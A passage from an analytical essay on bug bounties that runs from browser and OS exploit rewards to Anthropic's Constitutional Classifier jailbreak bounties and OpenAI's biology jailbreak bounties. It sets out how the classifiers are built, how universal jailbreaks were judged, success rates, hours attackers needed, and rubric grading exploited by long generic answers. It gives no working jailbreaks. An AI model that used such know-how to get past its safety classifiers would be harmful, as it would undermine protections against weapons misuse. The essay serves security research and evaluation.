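| Apple | Escape from Safari's sandbox, starting from a web page | up to $300,000 |
| Apple | Running code inside Safari's sandbox | up to $10,000 |
| Google | Lasting control of a Titan M chip, with no action by the user | up to $1,500,000 |
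| Google | A complete attack on Chrome | up to $250,000 |
| Google | A basic memory flaw in Chrome | $2,000 |

Microsoft has offered up to $250,000 for flaws in Hyper-V, the same as the top prize at Pwn2Own Berlin.

Apple's three browser rewards depend heavily on which defenses an attack defeats. A researcher who can run code inside Safari's sandbox has already found a serious flaw, but earns 30 times as much for also escaping the sandbox. Apple doubles a reward if the attack defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people spyware companies might target. It adds a further 50% if the flaw is new in test software, which brings the maximum to $5 million.

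### Rewards for defeating a named defense

In June 2013, Microsoft began offering up to $100,000 for a new way around the protections built into the latest version of Windows. The technique had to be "generic," meaning that it would help an attacker exploit a whole class of memory flaws rather than just one, and it had to work reliably under realistic conditions. James Forshaw, a British researcher, won the first $100,000 that October.

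Microsoft's requirement that a technique work on many flaws resembles AI companies' requirement that a jailbreak be universal. A vendor can fix a single flaw, but a technique that works on many flaws weakens the defense everywhere. Microsoft also offered up to $50,000 for an idea that would block the submitted technique.

Google's most specific reward of this kind concerns MiraclePtr, a defense against "use-after-free" flaws. These occur when a program frees a piece of memory but later uses a pointer to it (a record of its address). An attacker who has filled the memory with other data in the meantime can often take control of the program. MiraclePtr counts the pointers to each piece of memory. If any remain when Chrome frees the memory, MiraclePtr overwrites the contents and prevents its reuse until the last pointer is gone.

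Google relies heavily on MiraclePtr, a defense against the exploitation of use-after-free flaws in Chrome. Since Chrome 128, released in 2024, Google has treated the flaws MiraclePtr covers as stability problems and has not paid for them individually. It offers $250,128 to anyone who can bypass MiraclePtr and exploit one.

The rules are unusually precise about what counts as a failure of MiraclePtr. The entrant must supply a test case that a diagnostic build of Chrome labels "PROTECTED," which shows that MiraclePtr was supposed to stop the attack. The attack must still work in the ordinary release build, giving the entrant control over what Chrome writes to memory or which instruction it runs next. The entrant must also explain the technique in full.

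Google's rules also cover a known weakness in MiraclePtr. An attacker can sometimes exploit the pattern it writes over old memory. The rules exclude this technique from the bypass reward but offer $70,000 to $90,000 for a new demonstration of it, or up to $250,000 with a working exploit. Entrants therefore know in advance that the technique won't earn the main prize, and Google can't be accused of inventing the exception afterward.

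Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, announced that Micky had won its largest reward of 2024, $100,115, for bypassing a Chrome defense called MiraclePtr. Google kept the defense, raised the prize for bypassing it and, in the same year, stopped counting flaws protected by MiraclePtr as security problems. That is a reasonable response to one bypass, because a defense can still block most attacks after someone finds a way around it, especially if the vendor gets the full technique and can repair the gap.

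Another Chrome reward is for escaping the sandbox in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The sandbox is meant to contain the damage when an attacker exploits a flaw in V8. Entrants get a special build that already lets them read and change everything inside the sandbox, and they earn $5,000 for corrupting memory outside it or $20,000 for controlling what they write there. Google can therefore test the sandbox without waiting for someone to exploit a flaw in V8 first. When Google made the offer, it said the sandbox was not yet a full security boundary.

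Google's kernelCTF program invites people to break into several versions of the Linux kernel, including one with experimental defenses. Entrants can use flaws that are already public, so the reward depends less on finding a flaw than on the difficulty of exploiting it. SC Media's *Google ups Linux kernel vulnerability bounties* reported a $21,000 bonus in 2022 for beating the experimental defenses, with a maximum total of $133,337. Google said it hoped to learn "how hard (or easy)" the defenses were to bypass.

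Earlier that year, Google (2022) had begun paying at least $20,000 even for a duplicate flaw if the entrant exploited it in a new way. Every submission so far had used the same kernel feature, message queues, to leak information. A program that paid only for new flaws would have given people little reason to look for another method.

### Apple's Target Flags

A vendor and a researcher can disagree about how much control an attack gives. Apple introduced Target Flags in November 2025 to settle such disagreements mechanically, at least for some of its top rewards. According to Apple, the operating system picks random numbers each time it starts and stores them where any program can read them. The researcher then has to make the program under attack do something specific with those numbers.

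The crash log shows which of three levels the researcher reached, and each level corresponds to a reward. At the lowest level, the attacked program crashes with the random value in one of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the data the processor is working on. At the next, the program reads from or writes to a random address. At the highest, it tries to run code at that address.

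The numbers are not secret, so reading them proves nothing, but a program has almost no chance of crashing by accident with a particular 64-bit value in a register. The log is therefore checkable evidence that the attack worked, much like a pair of prime factors, although checking it requires running the attack again. Apple uses another flag for the database that records which apps may see a user's photos and other private data. This flag is an entry that grants no permissions, so a researcher who changes it shows that they can tamper with the database without exposing anybody's data.

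Apple says it pays for a confirmed flag without waiting for a fix. This removes much of the uncertainty for researchers, but Apple still decides whether an attacker could plausibly exploit a crash in the real world. Reports in research areas without flags still need a written analysis.

Apple has also had rewards that nobody claimed. Gatekeeper, which checks downloaded software on Macs, had been in the program since 2020, and by October 2025 Apple had never received a report of a complete bypass with no user interaction. Nobody had demonstrated broad unauthorized access to iCloud either. To encourage more research, Apple offered $100,000 for such a Gatekeeper bypass and $1 million for such access to iCloud.

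The Gatekeeper result depended on counting only bypasses that needed no user interaction. In 2021, malware called Shlayer used a flaw that let a downloaded program run without Gatekeeper's usual warning once the user double-clicked it. This apparently did not count because of the double-click, but it was a real failure of the defense. Apple's current rules are better on this point because a bypass can now earn the $100,000 reward even if the user must take the ordinary steps to open a downloaded app.

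### An unclaimed reward as a price

In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed using rewards to measure security. If a vendor offers a standing reward for any new flaw and nobody claims it, finding one presumably costs more than the reward. A vendor could raise the reward until somebody claimed it, and the final amount would be an estimate of the cost of breaking in.

Andy Ozment pointed out in 2004 that a bounty whose reward rises over time is a kind of auction. A researcher who finds a flaw while the reward is low may wait for it to rise, at the risk that someone else will report the flaw first. In 2006 Rainer Böhme compared bug challenges with brokers, insurance and "exploit derivatives," which are contracts that pay out if a flaw in a particular program becomes public by a set date. The price of a traded contract could change whenever new evidence appeared, whereas a bounty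 changes only when the vendor changes it. Such contracts have not caught on, so bounties remain one of the few public sources of prices for flaws.

Suppose a search costs a researcher *c* and has a probability *q* of finding a flaw that earns the reward *R*. The search is worthwhile on average if *qR* is greater than *c*, so an unclaimed reward suggests only that *c* is at least *qR*. By the reasoning Schneier applied to contests, a researcher with a 10% chance of collecting the $250,128 reward for MiraclePtr should spend no more than about $25,000 on the attempt.

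Even this lower figure depends on several conditions:

1. Capable people know about the offer, are allowed to enter, and have had enough time to try.
2. They expect the vendor to pay them if they succeed.
3. They have no better use for the flaw or for their time.
4. The failure condition covers the attacks that matter.
5. Finding a flaw has not become cheaper since they tried.

Vendors can influence the second condition. Duplicate reports and discretionary payments reduce *q*, while Target Flags increase it. Apple's $2 million reward may therefore support a stronger conclusion than the same amount offered at a panel's discretion. The Gatekeeper case shows how the fourth condition can fail.

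Exploit brokers are the main difficulty for the third. Wang and colleagues write that brokers' offers tend to be "orders of magnitude higher" than bounties, though brokers want a much narrower selection of flaws. The difference is smaller for the most valuable attacks. In April 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for an attack on an iPhone, which is 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's present top reward before bonuses. It offered up to $3 million for an attack on Chrome, or up to 12 times Google's present top reward for a full attack.

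These are advertised maximums, and brokers often pay in installments that stop if the vendor fixes the flaw. Even so, someone who already has a working Chrome attack could plausibly make much more by selling it to a broker. So if nobody had claimed Google's $250,000 reward, that would not show that such an attack costs more than that much to build.

But people do claim it. Micky received $250,000 in 2025, and *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW received the same amount in October 2026. Some researchers evidently prefer the vendor's money, perhaps because they want public credit or don't want to help spyware companies. Vendor bounties therefore provide some evidence about what it costs these researchers to find a flaw, but much less about people who would rather sell the flaw to a broker or use it themselves.

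### What happens when rewards rise

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), by Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner, was an early study of the Chrome and Firefox programs. Over three years, Chrome paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws, and Firefox paid about $570,000 for 190. Firefox paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, whereas Chrome usually paid less but occasionally much more. Rewarded flaws made up 28% of those that Chrome patched and announced, and 24% of those that Firefox did. Each program cost roughly as much as one full-time security engineer.

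Chrome got about 2.6 times as many reports for nearly the same money, which suggests that a small chance of a large prize motivates people. But the browsers differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rewards.

Wang and colleagues had better data. In July 2024 Google raised rewards in its main program, which covers its websites and cloud services but not Chrome. The maximum for the most sensitive targets rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. Using 957 flaws from 487 people, they compared the 18 months before the change with the first six months after it. They also looked at two Google programs whose posted rewards had not changed.

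| Type of flaw | Reports per month, before | Reports per month, after | Increase in reports | Increase in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 37% | 177% |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 55% | 230% |
| Exceptional reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 211% | 157% |

Economists measure this kind of response by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. The elasticity was 0.21 for all flaws, 1.34 for exceptional reports, and 7.2 for flaws in the most sensitive targets, although the plausible range for that last figure ran from 2.2 to 32. Reports of flaws in the most sensitive targets rose from about one every three months to more than three a month. The programs with unchanged rewards had no statistically significant increase.

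The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but the new group included several unusually productive people. Experienced researchers also found more of the most valuable flaws. The study cannot establish that the higher rewards caused all of these changes. The overall rise was not clearly distinguishable from existing trends and disappeared when cloud products were excluded. The result for the most sensitive targets was stronger.

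If the higher rewards caused that increase, it supports Schechter's idea but also limits what a bounty with few reports can show about security. Many of the flaws reported in late 2024 probably existed when the maximum reward was $31,337. Google had received few reports about its most sensitive systems partly because it paid too little for them.

### AI-written reports and AI-found flaws

A bounty program is sustainable only if reports take fairly little work to check. AI has made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist, and such reports have been a particular problem for volunteers who maintain free software.

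Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. The program had paid more than $100,000 for 87 genuine flaws since 2019. But the share of reports that identified real flaws had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, so maintainers had to read at least 20 reports, on average, to find one. Removing the reward gave people less reason to send guesses.

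Larger organizations also changed their programs. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, stopped accepting reports. GitHub split its program into a public and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source program. Google said "the vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in early 2027.

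Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, jokes that AI has become so good at helping people find flaws that Google had to close one of the doors, but Google's own explanation was that most of the reports were wrong. Both can be true, because the same tools can help an expert find real flaws and a beginner produce plausible but false reports. In autumn 2025, for example, Stenberg praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find dozens of real bugs in curl.

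Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the company also uses its Gemini models to find, sort and fix flaws in Chrome. An outside report of an easy flaw is worth less to a company that would soon have found it anyway. In spring 2026 Google cut the base reward for a Chrome memory flaw to $500, and researchers complained that some rewards were now a tenth of their former size. Google also asked for short reports with proof of the flaw. At the same time, it raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million and gave priority to flaws that are harder for AI tools to find.

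Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, reports that by October Google was raising some rewards again, and the base amount went to $2,000. Gangwar reports new rewards of up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws. The partial reversal suggests that the spring cuts were too large, although Google may also have wanted a different mix of reports.

AI tools are still finding real flaws. XBOW used an OpenAI model to build its full attack on Chrome in six days, whereas VUPEN's team spent about six weeks preparing to break a much older version of the browser in 2012. One Chrome release in November 2026 fixed 204 security issues, and Arntz (2026), in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*, reports that AI helped find two of the six most serious ones.

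Companies are also still putting more money into bounties. Google expected its total payments in 2026 to exceed the 2025 record despite the cuts to individual rewards. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a new program for flaws in its AI products. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its maximum reward for exceptional security flaws from $100,000, set in March 2025, to nearly $172,000, and announced an AI-assisted security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Hale (2026), in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, connects the increase to worries about AI attacks. The new maximum is more than three times what OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards.

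The claim that AI will end bug bounties looks too strong. AI has already ended or interrupted some programs that paid for almost any valid report and relied on volunteers to check them. Rich companies have responded by demanding better proof, restricting entry and shifting rewards toward difficult attacks. They may eventually need fewer outsiders if their own AI finds most flaws first, but their spending does not yet show such a decline.

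AI has a more immediate effect on what an unclaimed reward implies, much as it did on HAWK's record against human reviewers. Wang and colleagues deliberately ended their main analysis in 2024, before AI tools for finding flaws became common. A reward that nobody could profitably pursue then may be worth pursuing now, even if the software and the amount are unchanged.

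## Anthropic's bounties on its safety classifiers

Google's MiraclePtr reward goes to people who defeat one defense in Chrome. Since 2024, Anthropic has offered similar rewards for defeating Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first round. One team found one in a public demonstration in February 2025, and testers found five more in later programs. Anthropic then introduced two newer versions, and as of January 2026 nobody in its bounty program had found a universal jailbreak for either.

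The rules, models and classifiers all changed between rounds, so these results are not a clean record of one defense improving.

### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary English, of the topics the classifiers should block and those they should allow. In Anthropic's example, mustard is allowed and mustard gas is not. A version of Claude that was not trained to refuse requests writes questions and answers on all these topics. Anthropic then has language models translate and rephrase them, sometimes in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless questions written by contractors. It trains other Claude models on these examples to tell harmful material from harmless. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

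Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples from the list of harmless topics improved detection of attacks by over 40% at the same rate of false refusals, probably because the classifiers learned the boundary between harmless and harmful content more precisely.

The classifier that checks answers updates its running score after every token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the highest estimate so far, so it never falls. Some harmful text can still reach the user before the system stops the answer. In one test, this happened in 1.17% of 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts.

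### The 2024 prototype

Anthropic announced the first round in August 2024. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants to attack a prototype classifier system protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet and told them how the system worked. Over two months, 183 participants were active, which Anthropic defined as sending at least 15 requests and triggering the classifiers at least three times. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and the reward rose with the number answered, up to $15,000 per report.

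Participants filed 113 reports, and Sharma and colleagues analyzed 85 after removing duplicates and irrelevant entries. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, although nine contained more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five. The most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

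The often-quoted "3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues put the most likely total at 4,720 hours, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417. They divided the program into short periods, counted those in which each person had sent a request, and set the period length to match the hours reported by 69 participants, who may have overstated them. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. In 1998, Schneier considered $125 an hour a conservative rate for an expert. The prototype therefore withstood many hours of fairly cheap labor, some of it by newcomers.

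One report did appear to contain answers to all ten questions. The system had a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, so Sharma and colleagues did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. That is reasonable if the claim is about the classifier, but a real attacker would still have received the answers. By May 2025, Anthropic had begun treating jailbreaks caused by such failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

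The result also depends on the definition of "universal." Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a subject, but their test required all ten. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, restates their definition as success on "a majority of target queries." By that standard, the nine reports with more than six answers would all count, at least if answers needed only half the detail. The researchers reply that many of those answers were much less useful than their scores implied. They may well be right, but outsiders can check only the few redacted examples in the paper.

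### The cost of refusing too much

The prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, a rate that Sharma and colleagues called impractical.

Participants earned nothing for finding false refusals, and the ordinary users who would have faced them were not part of the contest. The round showed that classifiers can be hard to beat if they are allowed to block nearly half of all requests. This is useful to know early in a research project, but it is weak evidence about whether the classifiers would work in a product.

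Anthropic then worked to reduce false refusals. An improved system covering the same subjects refused 1.74% of traffic and blocked more of a sample of the participants' attacks. But the participants had designed those attacks to beat the old system, and nobody had yet tried to beat the new one. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations Anthropic sampled, too few to be statistically significant.

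An average over all users also doesn't show which users are refused most often. The same chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4% of ordinary chemistry conversations, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chemists might find such a system exasperating even though most people would never notice it.

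### What the drop from 86% to 4.4% measures

Anthropic's best-known figure for the classifiers comes from an automated test with no human attackers. Its researchers generated about 10,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at ten questions on chemical weapons and discarded any that failed even against a model without safeguards. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the remaining prompts without the classifiers and to 4.4% with the chemical-weapons classifiers added.

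The figure is the share of a fixed set of prompts that worked, not the chance that a determined person would succeed. About 440 of the 10,000 prompts still worked, though no single method got answers to all ten questions. The researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds partly based on performance on this kind of data, which may make the result look slightly better than it should. But they used a lower bar for harm than in the bounty, counting an answer if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers, including at least two harmful ones.

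Sharma and colleagues got very different percentages when they tested a random tenth of the requests that people had sent during the 2024 bounty. Claude without classifiers gave a successful answer to about 14% of these, and the prototype to 0.5%. Even a model with no safeguards succeeded on only about 16%, probably because participants had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Both tests show a large improvement, but the percentages depend on the prompts as well as the classifiers.

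### The February 2025 demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demonstration had eight questions about chemical weapons, which participants had to pass in order. There was no prize until February 5, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

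Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. These figures cover only people who passed the first question. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration in more than 800,000 chats.

No entrant passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two. A five-day contest would have given Anthropic another null result. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova won the $20,000 as a team, and Valen Tagliabue won the $10,000. Anthropic chose to pay the other two successful entrants as well, which brought the total to $55,000, or about $15 per hour of work by the 339 participants.

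Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. These figures are much more useful than the total of 3,700 hours because they concern people who succeeded. They suggest that a skilled and persistent person could break this system in about a week of full-time work.

Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got immediate feedback from an automated grader, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them after seeing the attacks. But a real attacker would have more than a week, and possibly more money.

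### How detailed an answer had to be

In both rounds, an AI model graded answers against a list of expected details, called a rubric. Anthropic built each rubric from details that recurred in an unguarded model's answers to the question. In 2024, an answer needed half of the unguarded model's average score to pass, and participants could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

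The required share varied more in the demonstration. It was lowest on the sixth question, where the passing score was 4 and the unguarded model averaged 9.6, so an answer needed 42% as much detail. On the second question the passing score was again 4, but the unguarded model averaged 4.4, so an answer needed 91% as much. Passing answers to that question averaged 4.8, slightly above the unguarded model's average. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the unguarded model's scores were consistently much higher, which is true of the other seven questions.

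Rubric grading can produce both false positives and false negatives. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports in 2024 had mostly exploited the grading with long, general answers that happened to contain the details listed in the rubric. In the demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that fixing this would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

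Deciding whether a jailbreak was universal also took human judgment, even with guidelines, because universality is a matter of degree, unlike whether a number has been factored. Anthropic called the attack by Hunter Senft-Grupp, one of the four winners, "borderline" because it needed substantial changes for some questions and extra help on the last. It ruled that two other successful entries were not universal under the contest guidelines. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that those entries used several separate jailbreaks.

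A passing answer may also be less dangerous than it looks, because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4's score on the GPQA science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

In a separate trial, 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a working jailbreak. Experts rated the jailbreak group's plans about the same as the internet group's, and the unguarded-model group's plans much higher. The groups were small and the trial tested only one jailbreak, so Anthropic warned against assuming the result applies to other jailbreaks.

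Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial answers would help with a long task. They assumed that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. The best participant in 2024 had gotten full detail on six of the ten questions, and they generously assumed half detail on the other four. The average chance of completing a step is then

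0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

An attacker's chance of completing all of 50 steps is 0.77⁵⁰ with the classifiers and 0.95⁵⁰ without them, so the classifiers reduce it by a factor of about 36,000. The researchers' simulation gives a median factor of about 100,000. The result depends heavily on the assumption that one mistake ruins the whole attempt. If the attacker gets a second, independent try at each step, the factor falls to about 13. For a task of ten steps with no second tries, it is about 8. The researchers describe the model as illustrative.

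### From May 2025 to January 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened an invitation-only bounty program to test unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak and ran until May 18. On May 22, the company moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4, which it released that day.

In its reports from that month, Anthropic mentioned only "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" from the bounty and other testing. Eight months later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* gave figures for four systems. The first guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results seem to include the May program. In the table, a serious break got answers to at least six of the eight questions at half detail or better, and a universal jailbreak got all eight.

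| Classifier system | Model it guarded | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Version with an internal probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

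The four universal jailbreaks of the first system took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the people who found them. The one against the second system took 100 hours.

The second system's main improvement was to judge each answer together with the request that led to it, since a harmful answer can look innocent on its own. This made it about 50% more expensive to run. The third reduced the cost by having a small classifier check everything and pass roughly a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. The fourth replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude already produces internally while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

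final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has already done most of it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% for the version in the 2025 paper. The company also advertises an 87% drop in refusals compared with that 2025 version, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third compared with the first system in the table, and the two systems in between refused slightly less than the newest one.

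These refusal rates are all far below the prototype's 44%, so the later bounty results are much more relevant to real products. The fourth system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks while refusing about one request in 2,000.

The comparison between systems is less reliable. For the third and fourth systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old questions and rubrics for practice. Higher rewards and practice materials should have helped people find universal jailbreaks, so the lack of any is encouraging. But the lower payments may have discouraged people from looking for partial jailbreaks, which make up most of the "serious" category. A single break is also too little evidence to show that the fourth system is stronger than the third.

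The third system also shows that a bounty can miss weaknesses. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for it, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert testers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anyone who saw only the bounty result would have been too confident in the system.

### How the results affected a release

Anthropic used the bounty results in deciding how to release Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make these weapons, its safeguards had to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which required them to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model.

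Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company applied these protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it had not determined whether the model needed them but could not rule it out. It lists the bounty among the measures that met the standard's requirements for outside attack testing and continued monitoring.

The February demonstration supplied much of the detailed evidence from human attackers, even though someone had won it. Anthropic argued that the standard required "significant obstacles" in the way of the likeliest routes to harm, not perfect safeguards. It argued that needing a jailbreak that took skilled people at least 33 hours was a significant obstacle compared with using the ones then freely available online. This is a sensible view of what a safeguard can do, but the standard is qualitative and Anthropic interpreted it for itself,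 so no particular bounty result would automatically have stopped the release.

The system people attacked in February also differed from the one Anthropic released in May. The demonstration concerned chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 initially covered only biological ones. Anthropic had also made the released classifiers smaller and set them to refuse fewer harmless requests, which it acknowledged might make them less robust. The May program more closely matched the released system, but Anthropic published few details of it at the time.

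Anthropic made one forecast that later events could contradict. It expected that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or roughly 36 to 73 days a year. It said that if they were far more common, it would very likely notice and consider costly fixes. A safeguard with that record could still be of some use, because the attackers who most worry Anthropic need help over weeks or months, whereas a cipher with a published break on 36 days a year would be worthless, since an attacker could record messages and wait for a break.

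Whether that works depends on how quickly the company can repair the classifiers. The bounties helped by supplying attacks to train on, a use that has little to do with proving security. Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 testing into an earlier and a later half. It had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false refusals on GPQA's biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one or two hours, though putting a new classifier into service can take days.

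Anthropic calculated that its top reward, by then $26,000, would pay $520 an hour to someone who found a good universal jailbreak in 50 hours. The expected rate is lower for anyone who might fail. The company also planned to watch black markets for signs that jailbreaks were selling for more than its rewards, as a rough check on whether the bounty was competitive. Software vendors face similar competition from exploit brokers.

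The link between such results and releases has since changed. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only under certain conditions (Anthropic, 2026).

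The company has also become less dependent on human participants to find weaknesses. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported comparing an automated attack system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The test used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human participants had weeks or months. A classifier that survives a bounty with human participants may therefore fail within two days against an attacker with similar tools.

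## OpenAI's biology bounties and other prizes for breaking AI models

Anthropic published enough about its bounties for outsiders to debate what they showed. OpenAI has offered prizes for universal jailbreaks of its biological safeguards since July 2025, but it has published the terms and apparently no results. Google's and Microsoft's bounties for their AI products generally don't pay for jailbreaks. Public contests against AI models have produced better numbers, mostly by testing behavior that is safe to make public.

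### Four sets of terms

OpenAI's first round, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. It offered $25,000 for one prompt that got all ten biology and chemistry questions answered, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered both prizes again that September. The testing dates for the April 2026 round come from heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

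| Announced | Model | Questions | Reward for one prompt | Reward for several prompts | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 | from July 29, 2025 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 | from September 16, 2025 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 5 | $25,000 | at OpenAI's discretion | April 28 to July 27, 2026 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, plus GPT-5.5 until July 27 | not stated for GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | at OpenAI's discretion | no end date |

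In every round OpenAI chose who could enter, required a non-disclosure agreement and kept smaller awards for partial success at its own discretion.

The number of questions matters because a single refusal fails the test. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an acceptable answer to each question, independent of the others. It will pass a ten-question test in about 11% of attempts and a five-question test in about 33%. The five-question April 2026 round was therefore easier to win for the same prize, unless its questions were harder or GPT-5.5's safeguards were stronger. OpenAI's announcements also set no limit on attempts. In 20 independent attempts, the same prompt would have about a 90% chance of passing the ten-question test at least once.

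Dropping the fixed $10,000 prize was a step backward, because someone trying to make a weapon would be willing to write a new prompt for each question. Anthropic's February 2025 demonstration offered fixed prizes for success with and without a universal jailbreak, and entrants won both.

The terms for ChatGPT agent required only that the prompt work from a clean chat. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds also required that it not trigger moderation. This is reasonable because OpenAI can suspend accounts that its monitoring flags, so an attack that triggers moderation may not work for long. But a person who gets five dangerous answers before losing an account still has the answers. Even if nobody won under the later terms, someone may have gotten every answer but triggered moderation.

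On July 9, 2026, with 18 days of GPT-5.5 testing left, OpenAI doubled the reward for both models. Perhaps nobody had won at $25,000 and OpenAI was raising the reward until somebody did, as Schechter proposed in 2002. Or perhaps somebody had won and OpenAI wanted more entries of that quality. OpenAI had reserved the full reward for the first universal jailbreak. The July announcement omits that limit, which would fit either explanation.

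### What outsiders can learn

No result from any round appears to be public. None of the four announcements gives the outcome of an earlier round. Results could also appear in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. The sections on jailbreak testing in the cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cover work by OpenAI and by outside testers it invited, but don't mention the bounties. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, more than five weeks after the GPT-5.5 testing period ended and nearly a year after the GPT-5 round began.

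As a result, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has won OpenAI's bounties. When Telegram's contests ended without a winner, people could at least argue about what that meant. With OpenAI's bounties, they would see the same silence whether nobody had tried, a hundred experts had failed, or someone had won in an afternoon.

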